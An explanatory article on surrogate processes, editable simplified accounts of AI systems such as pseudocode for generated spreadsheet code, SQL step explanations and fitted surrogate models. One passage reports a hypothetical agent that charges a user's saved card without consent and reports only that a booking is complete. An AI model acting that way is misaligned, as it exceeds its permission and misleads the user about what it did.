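# Surrogate processes: simplified, editable accounts of how an AI system works, as a means of user control

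## What is a surrogate process, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A surrogate process is a simplified account of how an AI system produces its output, which a person can edit to change what the system does. Michael Terry and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. Their main example is a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues. The user asks in ordinary English for an operation on the data, a language model writes code to do it, and the tool turns the code into pseudocode, a description of the steps in plain words. The user can change a step by rewriting its description, without having to read the code, and the model then writes new code from the corrected description.

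### From giving commands to describing outcomes

The problem that surrogate processes are meant to solve comes from a change in how people use computers. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, divides the history of computer use into three periods. From about 1945, people handed over a complete batch of instructions, often on punched cards, and collected the printout the next morning. From about 1964, they could give one command, look at the result and choose the next, and menus and icons kept that pattern. With systems such as ChatGPT, they describe the result they want and leave the steps to the machine, which Nielsen calls "intent-based outcome specification".

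Nielsen's example is a science-fiction magazine cover showing a cowboy dressed as an astronaut under a pair of red moons. Making it in the Photoshop of 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands, but an image generator gave him four candidates within seconds. He didn't like the space suits. Someone who had drawn them by hand would have known which operation to redo, but Nielsen could only suggest running the generator again. He remarks that people find it harder to correct a result when they don't know how it was made.

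In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen later described the user's new role as that of a supervisor. He expects people to manipulate plans instead of controls, for instance by reordering a travel itinerary that the system proposes. This is a designer's forecast, but it is close to what Terry and colleagues have in mind.

### The gulfs between a person and a machine

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gulfs that make it hard to get a machine to do what one wants, and *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) sets them out in detail. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goals and the commands a system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation lies between the system's state and those goals. Suppose an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but the only gauge shows the current level. The display has all the necessary information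 but in the wrong terms, so the operator has to watch the gauge, remember earlier readings and work out the rate in their head. A second gauge that shows the rate directly would remove that work.

The general remedy in that paper is to match the interface's level of description to the level at which the person thinks about the task. A language close to the user's own concepts makes the expected tasks easy, but it can make other tasks awkward or impossible to express. Any simplified description of an AI's method will have the same trade-off.

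Terry and colleagues reworked this scheme for systems that take a description of a desired outcome, and defined three objectives. Specification alignment is agreement on *what* to produce. The user states a wish, checks how the system has interpreted it and corrects the interpretation. Process alignment is agreement on *how* to produce it, including control over details such as which documents a model may use or whether the computation runs locally or in the cloud. Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the output.

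Each objective has its own gulf, and the one that matters here is the Process Gulf, the difference between how a person and an AI achieve an outcome, and between the representations each uses. This gulf can be wide in image generation. A diffusion model, which many image generators use, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. A painter who wants a lower horizon can paint it lower, but the diffusion model works on arrays of numbers and has no step at which it places the horizon. Language models also use representations unlike a person's, since they process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers.

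Most of the Process Gulf falls within Norman's gulf of execution, because the user is trying to control the system. Part of it falls within the gulf of evaluation, because seeing how the system reached an answer can help the user judge it.

The distinction between what and how matters even when the output is good, because the process can still go wrong. Long and Chilton (2026) give an example in *SPEAR*, which is about agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, often with software tools. (*Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which answer queries, and from copilots, which assist inside a program the user already has open.) In the example, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent books the right flight, but the company's payment account has expired, so it charges the user's own saved card without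 the user's agreement. It reports only that the booking is complete.

Long and Chilton therefore narrow process alignment to the question of when an agent should act, ask, defer or pause. A rule that makes the agent ask before it changes the payment method would have prevented the trouble, and someone could write that rule without a description of the agent's whole method.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, almost never measure how much control users have over a model's process. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two outside coders rate eleven benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight properties, three of which come from Terry and colleagues' objectives. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, scored above zero on user control over how a model reaches its answer.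 It scored 1 because users influence the process only indirectly. The audit examined what benchmarks measure, not how controllable the systems themselves are.

The paper also argues that a deployed system's behaviour depends on the model, the software around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and the setting. In the spreadsheet tool, the surrogate is part of the surrounding software, so testing the model alone would not cover it.

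### Two wordings of the definition

Terry and colleagues propose addressing the Process Gulf by leaving the AI's actual process alone and giving the user something easier to work with. The abstract of the paper's first version describes a surrogate process as a "simplified, separately derived, but controllable" representation of the AI's actual process. A later version defines the term more loosely, as any alternative, controllable formulation of a process that is "reverse-engineered or made available". Following it need only produce an outcome substantially similar to the original one.

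This change in wording seems to affect what counts as a surrogate process. Suppose a system makes a picture by diffusion and then works out a list of ordinary photo-editing steps that gives nearly the same picture. The list would be useful and the user could edit it, but it would not describe anything the diffusion model did. The later wording seems to include this list as a surrogate process. The first wording does not, because it requires a representation of the actual process, and a representation can be accurate or inaccurate. It hardly makes sense to ask whether the list is accurate when all it does is produce a similar picture.

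The name comes from *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, usually in order to explain it. Terry and colleagues cite LIME, a technique for explaining a model's predictions, as an example. A surrogate process also has to let users change an AI system's behavior by editing the simplified account of it, which nobody expects of a surrogate model.

Terry and colleagues give two reasons for settling the method after the output exists. First, reliable controls over a model's actual process are hard to build, and a capable AI may be able to produce a result first and then work backwards to a more controllable way of producing it. Second, users often lack the information to choose a method in advance. For example, someone with access to a fast, weaker coding model and a slow, stronger one may learn which they prefer only after seeing what the fast one produces. This second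 reason supports late choices in general more than it supports surrogates, since the user in this example would only need to switch models.

Working backwards is also practical only when a wrong first attempt does little harm. A wrong attempt at spreadsheet code wastes a few seconds, but if the system books the wrong flight, the user has already paid for it by the time they see the mistake.

### What the three conditions rule out

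A line-by-line translation of a program from Python into C, another programming language, is not a surrogate process because it is not *simplified*. The translation is separate from the original, and a user can edit and run it, but a person who couldn't follow the Python will understand the C no better.

A surrogate must be *separately derived*, which rules out direct controls. PromptPaint, a research system for making images, lets the user switch prompts while the model is working, so that one prompt guides, for example, the first third of the process and another guides the rest. Terry and colleagues rightly count this as process alignment, but it doesn't involve a surrogate, because the user changes the actual process as it runs rather than a separate representation of it.

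A surrogate process must be *controllable* by the user. Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products show the user a summary of it. The summary is a separate piece of text and is simpler than whatever happened in the network, but if the user can only read it, it is an explanation rather than a surrogate process.

An explanation lacks write-back, the step by which an edit to the surrogate changes what the system does. The spreadsheet tool performs this step by sending the edited pseudocode to the model as new input. Hutchins and colleagues saw the need for something similar in 1985. They noted that a command that lists files prints only their names, and that operating on a printed name does nothing to the file. In the interfaces they admired, users could act on an object by acting on its picture.

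Write-back through a language model is less dependable than dragging an icon, because the model rewrites the program and may alter parts that the user left alone. A basic check is to send the surrogate back unedited and measure how often the original behaviour returns. This rate is the surrogate's round-trip stability.

Even a stable surrogate can be wrong about the process. Suppose a program deletes every row of a table that lacks a price, and its surrogate reads "delete the rows from March". If all the March rows lack a price and no other rows do, the two give identical results. Their output agreement, the share of cases in which surrogate and system give the same result, is perfect on this table. But if someone fills in one of the March prices, the program keeps that row and the surrogate would still delete it. Faithfulness is a stricter standard than output agreement. It is how well the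 surrogate matches the process it represents, including when something changes. One way to test it is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a process, made to see or control what follows. Faithfulness matters for editing because a user who changes "March" to "April" in this surrogate is correcting a rule that the program never contained.

### Program, actions or computation

People who ask how an AI did something may be asking about the program it wrote, the sequence of actions it took, or the computation inside the network. A surrogate can represent any of these, but a good surrogate for one may give little information about the others.

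The pseudocode represents the program. The tool derives it from the code by fixed rules, so it can accurately describe what happens to the data, but it contains almost nothing about why the network produced this code rather than some other code. Terry and colleagues nevertheless present it as a representation of the system's "actual, underlying process". That is defensible from the spreadsheet user's point of view, because the program is what changes the spreadsheet. But their leading example therefore offers little evidence that anyone can build a surrogate for the network's own computation.

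An agent's work is naturally represented as a series of actions, and readable representations of these actions already help people. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared showing an agent's finished run as a chat with showing it as a workflow of connected steps. People who saw the workflow scored 0.82 on average on a measure of how well they understood the process, significantly higher than with the chat. They also validated the agent's work successfully more often in every task, though the size of the difference varied considerably. One fault, a missing dependency between two steps, was hard to spot in the final output but visible in the workflow. Such a workflow becomes a surrogate process once editing it changes what the agent does.

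A list of actions can still leave out the reasons for them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) studied a spreadsheet agent that showed its work one step at a time. Participants liked this because it made checking easier. They could see which cells had changed but not why, and one complained that the agent gave no reason for choosing one option when several were available.

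The computation inside the network is the hardest of the three to represent. Terry and colleagues point out that researchers needed significant effort to explain how even a one-layer network learns modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. They concede that the Process Gulf, like the gulfs in specification and evaluation, may never close completely for sufficiently advanced systems, at least without enormous advances in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of a network compute.

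They reply that control rarely requires a complete account of the system. One can describe an AI system at many levels of abstraction, from its overall goal down to single computations, and a user can often get meaningful control without the lowest level. The spreadsheet tool supports this, but it has an advantage that many systems lack, because its network produces the result through a program that software can translate into plain words. When a network produces an image or a medical opinion directly, there is no such program to translate.

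## How does an editable restatement of generated code work?

The spreadsheet tool runs a program that the user never sees, and shows a plain-English version of it instead. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool, which is an add-in for Excel. Liu and colleagues built it to help people phrase their requests, not to explain the AI, although Terry and colleagues later read it as a surrogate process. Someone may know exactly what they want from a spreadsheet, but only some ways of asking for it will lead a language model to write the right code. Liu and colleagues call the search for a phrasing that works *abstraction matching*, because the request has to be about as detailed as the operations the system can perform.

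In *grounded abstraction matching*, the tool describes the code as a request that the user could have typed to get the same code. The user can learn from this wording, or edit it and send it back. The description therefore has to both explain the current program and work as the next command.

### From a request to a program and back

In the paper's main example, a journalist has a table of astronauts. One column gives each astronaut's total hours in space and another lists their missions, separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length".

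The tool combines her request and her table into a prompt that looks like the start of a Python program. The prompt names the programming language and Pandas, a Python library for working with tables, followed by code that loads the data and a comment containing the request. Codex, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code, continues the program. The tool runs the completed program and adds a new column to the spreadsheet.

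The journalist sees two numbered steps next to the spreadsheet. Step 1 adds a column for the mission length. Step 2 gives the calculation that fills it: "column 'Space Flight (hr)' divided by count 'STS' from column 'Missions'".

The request didn't include a method for finding the number of missions, so the model made one up. It counted how often "STS", the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, appears in the list. This fails for anyone who flew on other spacecraft. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space over two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz, so his average is 1,653.5 hours. The program finds one "STS" and returns 3,307. Buzz Aldrin never flew on the Shuttle, so the program divides by zero and his cell stays empty.

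The empty cells make the journalist suspicious, and she finds the cause in step 2. She rewrites that step to count the commas in the mission list and add one. She could also add or delete steps. When she presses "Update & Go", the tool joins all the steps into one long request and sends it through the whole process again. Codex writes a new program, and the tool produces a new column and a new set of steps.

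The mistake is easy to notice in this example partly by luck. The table that Liu and colleagues later gave to their study participants has 23 astronauts. Counting "STS" leaves the cells of three Apollo-era astronauts empty and gives three other astronauts, including Acaba, a wrong number that looks normal. Without those three Apollo-era astronauts, nothing in the new column would look wrong, and the user would have to read step 2 or check the arithmetic to discover the mistake.

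### Why fixed rules do the translation

Translating Python into English symbol by symbol wouldn't work, because the same symbols can mean different things. In Pandas, the square brackets in `df['Missions']` pick out a column, while those around the 0 in `df['Missions'].str[0]` pick out the first character of each entry in that column. The `.str` is there only because of how Pandas works, and it would mean nothing to most spreadsheet users.

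The tool therefore first converts the program into an intermediate representation, a small language of table operations such as selecting rows, picking a column or adding a new one. It works out whether each part of the program is a table, a column or a piece of text, which determines what the brackets mean. Each operation has a template for its English wording. A chain of operations on one thing becomes a list of instructions: select column "Missions", then count "STS". An operation that combines two things, such as a division, becomes a single phrase, as in step 2 above.

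Liu and colleagues mention having a language model write the descriptions as an option for later work. Fixed rules always describe the same operation in the same words, so users can learn phrases that work and reuse them. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), who present a similar tool for databases in *SQLucid*, add that language models can make up steps. A description generated from the code by fixed rules can't include a step that the code lacks.

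But the rules cover only part of Python, leaving out function definitions, loops and if-statements. In the study, the tool failed to produce a description for 13 of 159 queries. Some programming jargon also gets through. One description ended with the step "len", Python's name for the length of something, and another used "NotEq" for "not equal to". One participant copied "NotEq" into their own requests.

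A rule-based description can also be ambiguous. One participant asked for hours in space divided by the number of missions, and Codex left out a pair of brackets. Its program divided the hours by the number of commas and then added one to the result, which gives Acaba an average of 3,308 hours. The tool's description was "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count "," from column Missions + 1". Most people would probably read that as the correct calculation. The participant added brackets to the step and sent it back, but the tool described the new program in the same words, so the participant could not tell from the description alone whether the correction had worked.

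### What happens when nobody edits anything

Liu and colleagues also tested the tool's round-trip stability by sending the steps back unchanged and comparing the new program and its output with the originals.

They did this with 126 spreadsheet problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 191 queries that participants typed during the study. The output was the same for 85.7% of the forum problems and 84.8% of the participants' queries. The code was identical less often (58.7% and 72.8%), but many of the differences are harmless. For example, Codex sometimes adds a line that prints the table.

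The remaining 15% matters for editing. A user who corrects one step of a five-step description would expect the other four to stay as they were, but Codex writes the whole program again from all five sentences. In the test, the result changed about one time in seven even though nobody had edited the description. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the untouched steps stay the same after a real edit, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

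Repeated edits could make this worse. If each round had an independent 15% chance of an unwanted change, only about 61% of users would get through three rounds without one. The true share is probably higher, since a description that gets through one round without an unwanted change may be more likely to get through the next. The tool also writes a new description after every edit, so users can catch an unwanted change if they reread all the steps and not just the one they corrected.

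The 85% figure measures output agreement on a single table, so it can count two different programs as equivalent. The test also measured stability rather than correctness, so some of the changed results may have been improvements.

Codex is an early model, so its score is mainly of historical interest. Nobody seems to have repeated this test with a model from 2025 or 2026. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) comes closest, but its test concerns program execution and is stricter, because the return trip has to restore the original exactly. Letting the models reflect on their answers and revise them didn't make them reliable at this, and the gains levelled off after the first revision. This gives some reason to doubt that round trips have become reliable in general, but spreadsheet requests still need a new measurement.

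### Wording for people and wording for the model

Each step is both a description for the user and a command to Codex, so Liu and colleagues had to choose words that worked for both. Programmers call a piece of text a "string", and this word was very effective at indicating the data type to Codex, but most spreadsheet users don't know it. The researchers switched to "text" after checking that Codex interpreted it consistently. They had to make similar choices elsewhere, such as between "average", which is friendlier, and "mean", the name of the Python function.

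Counting was harder because Python numbers the items in a list from zero. If a user asked for "the first item", Codex correctly produced item 0, but if they asked for "the item in position 1", it produced item 1, which is the second in the list. The tool deals with this by adding one to such numbers before it displays them and subtracting one before it sends them back. It recognises the numbers by matching the sentence against templates, so a user who phrases the position unexpectedly could still get the wrong item. Liu and colleagues describe the fix as ad hoc.

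Because each step is both an explanation and a command, the tool can simplify only so much. An ordinary explanation could summarise ten operations in one sentence or use a diagram, but these steps have to keep every detail the model needs to rebuild the program.

### Did the restatement help people?

Liu and colleagues tested the tool with 24 people, half of whom used a different version. The comparison was demanding because the other version also had editable steps. Its steps started out blank, though, so people had to break the task down themselves. It also let them specify the form of the answer and reminded them not to rely on background knowledge that the model might lack.

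Each participant had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks: counting New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, calculating the astronauts' average mission length, and finding houses that met three criteria. Everyone completed every task, so the study couldn't show a difference in success rates.

The study also showed no clear difference in effort. People with the restated code took 32 minutes and 38 seconds on average, compared with 27 minutes and 51 seconds for the others (p = 0.13). They also needed slightly more queries on each task, with the largest gap on the houses (4.5 against 2.4). Liu and colleagues report that the differences in queries weren't statistically significant, and neither were those in the workload and usability questionnaires. With twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

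The two groups seemed to repair mistakes differently. In the task about houses, Codex often checked only one or two of the three criteria. People who could read what the program had done tended to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it. Across all tasks, the researchers counted 19 cases in which someone with the restatement moved on to a next step, compared with 7 in the other group. People without the restatement more often wrote out their own steps or used code-like symbols.

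The difference in strategies is plausible, but the statistical test adds little support for it. Liu and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 70.3 with 13 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, but a statistic of that size would give a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. An ordinary chi-squared test on the totals in the paper gives a statistic of about 29 and a p-value of about 0.006. Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treats every change to a query as independent, and each participant made many. The two researchers who labelled the changes also agreed on only 57.3% of the strategy labels before discussing their disagreements.

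The interviews and individual cases are more informative. In the Super Bowl task, one participant asked how many games the city of New Orleans had won, and Codex counted the games that New Orleans had *hosted*. This gave a plausible answer of three, when the correct answer for this table was one. But the first step of the restatement was "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and the participant changed it to select rows where the winner was the New Orleans Saints. Another participant remembered noticing the same mistake immediately. Seven of the twelve people who had the restatement said they had learned words from it that worked with the system. The paper's title comes from one of them, who had little programming experience.

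The restatement helped some people find mistakes and learn what to type, but the study doesn't show that it made them faster or more accurate. The participants were also more skilled than the tool's intended users. Fourteen of the 24 described themselves as moderately or highly experienced programmers. The tables had roughly 25 rows, so participants could check many of the results by eye.

### Changing one part of a database query

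Database researchers have tried a different kind of write-back. People usually query databases in a language called SQL. An SQL query is made up of clauses that, for example, name the tables to use, set a condition that rows must meet, or sort the results. A mistake in one place can ruin the entire result. *QueryGym* (2025) gives an example where one failed step makes a large model's whole query useless, whereas splitting the query into separate steps makes it possible to repair only the step that failed.

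*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a system built on this idea. A model writes an SQL query from the user's question, and STEPS splits the query into clauses. Fixed rules translate each clause into English. For instance, the keyword SELECT becomes "Return". STEPS then lists the clauses in the order the database executes them, which differs from their order in the query.

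When the user edits a step, STEPS compares the old and new wording. If the user has only replaced the name of a column or table, or a value such as a number, STEPS makes the same replacement in the SQL. It can also add or remove a column by rule. For anything more complicated, a neural network rewrites the corresponding clause. STEPS then puts the query back together, changing the other clauses only if they conflict with the new one. For example, if the new clause mentions a table that the query didn't use before, STEPS adds that table.

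This avoids much of the risk in the spreadsheet tool, where every edit makes the model rewrite the whole program. Tian and colleagues criticise that design in the SQLucid paper because it doesn't allow precise corrections. STEPS can still change more than the user intended, though. If a query has two sorting clauses at the same level, STEPS keeps only the first, so a sorting step the user has just added could disappear.

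Tian and colleagues tested how well write-back could work under ideal conditions by simulating a user who notices every mistake and always describes the right correction. On Spider, a standard set of database questions, the share of queries that matched the correct one rose from 57.6% to 97.9%, while three earlier interactive systems reached between 64% and 67%. The simulation probably overstates how well STEPS would work with real users. The researchers made the simulated corrections by running their own translation rules on the correct clauses and rewording the results with a paraphrasing program. They had created the network's training data in much the same way, and real people are less predictable.

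Another test compared the two write-back methods, starting from a better model that got 74.5% right by itself. The rules alone raised accuracy to only 78.8%, while the network alone raised it to 98.1%, as did the two combined. Adding the rules to the network made the system faster but not more accurate. The rules may still be valuable to users, because replacing a column name by rule can't alter anything else in the clause.

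### Results with people who query databases

STEPS did much better in its user study than the spreadsheet tool did in its own. Each of the 24 participants used STEPS and two other systems, with ten minutes on each to work on eight tasks. MISP asks the user yes-or-no questions about the query, and DIY offers alternatives in drop-down menus. Ten participants had never used SQL.

SQLucid, which came a year later, uses the same translation and write-back as STEPS but makes the steps easier to check. Pointing at a column name in a step highlights that column in the database, and clicking on a step shows the data at that point in the query. Thirty people compared SQLucid with MISP and DIY, again with eight tasks and ten minutes for each system.

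| Study | System | Tasks finished (of 8) | Share of finished tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS, 24 people | STEPS | 6.7 | 86% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 68% |
| | MISP | 3.0 | 57% |
| SQLucid, 30 people | SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 67% |
| | MISP | 3.0 | 56% |

The differences between the systems were statistically significant in both studies and large enough to matter in practice. They are good evidence that editable steps work better than yes-or-no questions or menus. It's less clear which feature caused the improvement. People using STEPS or SQLucid could read a full explanation and rewrite any part of it, while the other systems restricted what they could change. Neither study included a version in which people read the steps but had to correct mistakes by rephrasing their original question.

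The results for STEPS and SQLucid are almost identical, which suggests that the written steps account for most of the benefit. This comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed, but a smaller study also supports that conclusion. Tian and colleagues had eight people use SQLucid with and without its additional features. With the written steps alone, they finished 4.9 tasks and got 81.6% of those right. With highlighting and intermediate results as well, they finished 6.4 and got 84.3% right. The additional features seem to have increased people's speed more than their accuracy.

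Even with the better systems, about one in seven finished queries was wrong. People using SQLucid still rated their confidence in the final queries at 6.4 out of 7 on average. Readable steps can make people more confident in a query even when it is wrong.

It's hard to notice a missing step in an explanation. The SQLucid paper describes a fictional user who asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. The system finds the most popular destination using only January, and ignores the year. She changes "January" to "between January and March", adds a step for 2022, and is satisfied with the new answer. But the second half of the explanation, which counts the flights from each airport to that destination, contains no date, so the answer could still be wrong if she wanted only flights from that quarter.

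A step can also sound right but not match the data. To see how well an experienced user could do, one of the researchers used SQLucid on 100 tasks and solved 89. One of the failed tasks asked about French citizens. The query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database listed it as "France".

For people who know SQL, *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes a simpler option, an editor that shows the generated query and lets them change it directly. The database then runs exactly what they submit, so no model has to interpret the edit. Beyond spreadsheets and databases, *NaturalEdit* (2025) uses plain-language editing to modify code.

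The database results also predate current models. In the main SQLucid study, the underlying model's first query was correct in only 48% of tasks, which left people with a lot to repair. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the advantage over menus might shrink. We also can't tell from this study whether people would still read the steps carefully enough to catch an occasional mistake, because about half of the first queries were wrong.

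## Can a simple model fitted to a system's behaviour be used to steer it?

The spreadsheet and database tools start from code. A network that scores loan applications gives only a score, so there is nothing to translate into plain words. But anyone who can run the network can feed it many applications, record the scores and train a simple model on the pairs. The result is a surrogate model, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree. (Engineers use the same term for a fast stand-in for a slow simulation. As Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out, that kind is often as opaque as what it replaces.)

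A simple model fitted to a system's behaviour is easy to read and edit, but whether an edit affects the system depends on how the two are connected.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one decision at a time. In one example, a program sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain the program's decision on a post, LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted and records the program's output for each. It then gives each word a weight, so that the weights of the words in a copy add up to roughly the program's output for that copy. Copies closer to the original post count for more when LIME chooses the weights.

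In general, LIME chooses the explanation $\xi(x)$ as follows:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\bigl[\,\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)\,\bigr]$$

- $x$ is the input to explain, and $f$ is the original system. Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the post belongs to a given class.
- $g$ is a candidate simple model, and $G$ is the family it comes from, such as all linear models.
- $\pi_x$ measures how close another input is to $x$.
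- $\mathcal{L}$ is the local error, which is large if $g$ imitates $f$ badly on inputs near $x$.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights.
- "arg min" means picking the $g$ that makes the total in brackets as small as possible.

For linear models, the local error is a weighted sum of squared differences:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

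Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ represents that copy as a list with a one for each word it keeps and a zero for each word it lacks. The closeness $\pi_x(z)$ is $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly closeness falls as distance grows. For text, the penalty sets a hard limit on the number of words, because it is zero up to that limit and infinite beyond it.

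The newsgroup program correctly classified 94% of posts it hadn't seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

LIME's weights hold only for inputs close to the one being explained. Other methods are designed to imitate the whole system, often with a decision tree, in which each branch is a series of tests on the input that ends in an answer.

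An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It fits a decision tree to a neural network's answers. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data further down the tree because fewer examples reach each branch. TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on a branch and get the network's answers for them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question in the tree. It always extends the tree where this could most improve agreement with the network, and in the experiments it stopped at 15 questions.

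On four datasets, the trees gave the same answer as the network in 86% to 96% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik call this fidelity, but it measures only whether the outputs agree, not faithfulness in the stricter sense. The trees were still useful predictors. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data 71.0%.

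A policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, is harder to imitate because a small mistake can lead to situations the original would never have reached. VIPER, the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), deals with this in rounds. It records what the network does while playing and trains a decision tree on those choices. Then the tree plays, and VIPER looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached. It adds these choices to the data and trains a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the best tree overall.

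VIPER also concentrates on situations where a mistake is expensive. It samples each situation $s$ in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward the network can expect from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$. The difference is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. This seems to make the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and answers) for a perfect score, while a similar method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

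### Why editing the fitted model changes nothing by itself

Suppose a bank's network gives each applicant a score, and the bank lends to those who score at least 0.5. One applicant gets 0.36. Someone fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around this applicant and gets

score = 0.20 + 0.25 × (steady job) + 0.20 × (savings) − 0.30 × (moved recently)

where each item is 1 if true and 0 if not. All three are true of the applicant, so the formula gives 0.35, which is close to the network's 0.36. The user thinks that moving house shouldn't count against people and changes −0.30 to 0. The formula now gives 0.65, enough for a loan. But the bank still sends the application to the network, which still returns 0.36, and the applicant is refused exactly as before.

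The bank could use the edited formula instead, but that formula was only meant to describe cases near this one. Even before the edit, it gives −0.10 for someone who has moved recently and has neither a job nor savings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LIME's linear model can predict any real number, even when it is approximating a probability.

An edit to the simple model affects the system's behaviour only if someone adds a way to apply it, called write-back. They can run the edited model instead of the original, retrain the original to match the edit, or turn the edit into a rule that overrides the original in particular cases.

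### Running the simple model instead

Bastani and colleagues used VIPER's trees in place of the networks. For a toy version of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes and used a program to check whether it could ever lose. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle sometimes wobbled and missed. They added one question at the top of the tree, which led to a safer move in that situation, then ran the check again and proved that the edited tree would never lose.

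This is write-back in its simplest form, because the edited tree itself plays the game. But the original network didn't lose in the situation that the check had found, so the researchers were repairing a mistake that only the tree made. They add that they couldn't rule out other faults in the network. Someone who edits a surrogate to correct the system may likewise be correcting a fault that only the surrogate has.

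The other drawback is that a simple model may not perform well enough, or may stop being simple. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the extracted tree earned about 4% less reward than the network and had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same problem with VIPER's deep trees in general, because a person can't work through the rules behind an action unaided, although the rules can always be traced.

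### Retraining the original

Retraining keeps the more capable system. Ribeiro and colleagues tried a version of this with crowd workers who had no training in machine learning. The workers saw LIME's explanations of ten newsgroup posts and marked words that the program should ignore. The researchers removed those words from the data, retrained the program and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

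The original program was right on only 57.3% of a separate collection of religious and atheist web pages. The retrained programs did much better on these pages, which the workers had never seen. The workers' edits therefore improved the original system without any programming.

The method suits a program whose input is a list of words, because deleting a word leaves the rest of the list intact. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative by Teso and Kersting. If the user marks a feature as irrelevant, the system creates copies of the example in which only that feature differs, and uses them in later training.

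Retraining is slow and can be expensive, and people who use someone else's model often can't do it at all. It also doesn't guarantee the result the user wants. The new model may stop using the feature the user marked but rely on a closely related one instead, or it may change in ways nobody asked for.

### Overriding the original in particular cases

Daly and colleagues wanted edits to take effect at once, so they changed the model's inputs rather than the model itself. In their example, a bank approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26, but its model learned from old decisions and may still reject applicants aged between 26 and 30.

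One tool shows the user a rule that explains the model's decisions and lets the user edit it, for example by lowering the minimum age from 30 to 26. If the model then rejects an application from a 28-year-old who meets the other conditions, the tool changes the age on the application to one above 30, runs the model again and returns the new answer.

Running the model with a different age is a small intervention that shows whether age was the reason an applicant was rejected. An applicant whom the model would reject for some other reason stays rejected. A simpler tool could just turn the rejection into an approval, without testing whether age was the reason for it.

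An edit to a rule works only as well as the rule describes the model. If the model doesn't use age, for example, changing the age won't change its answer. Edits can also contradict each other as they accumulate, a problem that Daly and colleagues set aside by assuming that no two rules conflict. They describe the method as a patch and don't expect it to beat a model retrained on enough correct data.

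A person can also override a system by taking over from it. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *Trust me on this*, showed 160 people short summaries of how a simulated car drives. People whose summaries used better-chosen examples were better at recognising when to take control. The summaries gave them no way to change how the car drove.

### When people edit the model itself

The best-known editing tools avoid the problem of write-back because the simple model is the system itself, not a surrogate for it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing generalized additive models. These models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so the effect of age, for example, is a curve that a user can plot and redraw. The model calculates its predictions from these curves, so an edit takes effect exactly as drawn.

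The researchers used the tool on a model that predicts who will die of pneumonia, trained on data from 14,199 patients. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could therefore have turned away people who needed that care. The researchers removed the effect of asthma from the model. They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, and raised it to match that of slightly younger patients.

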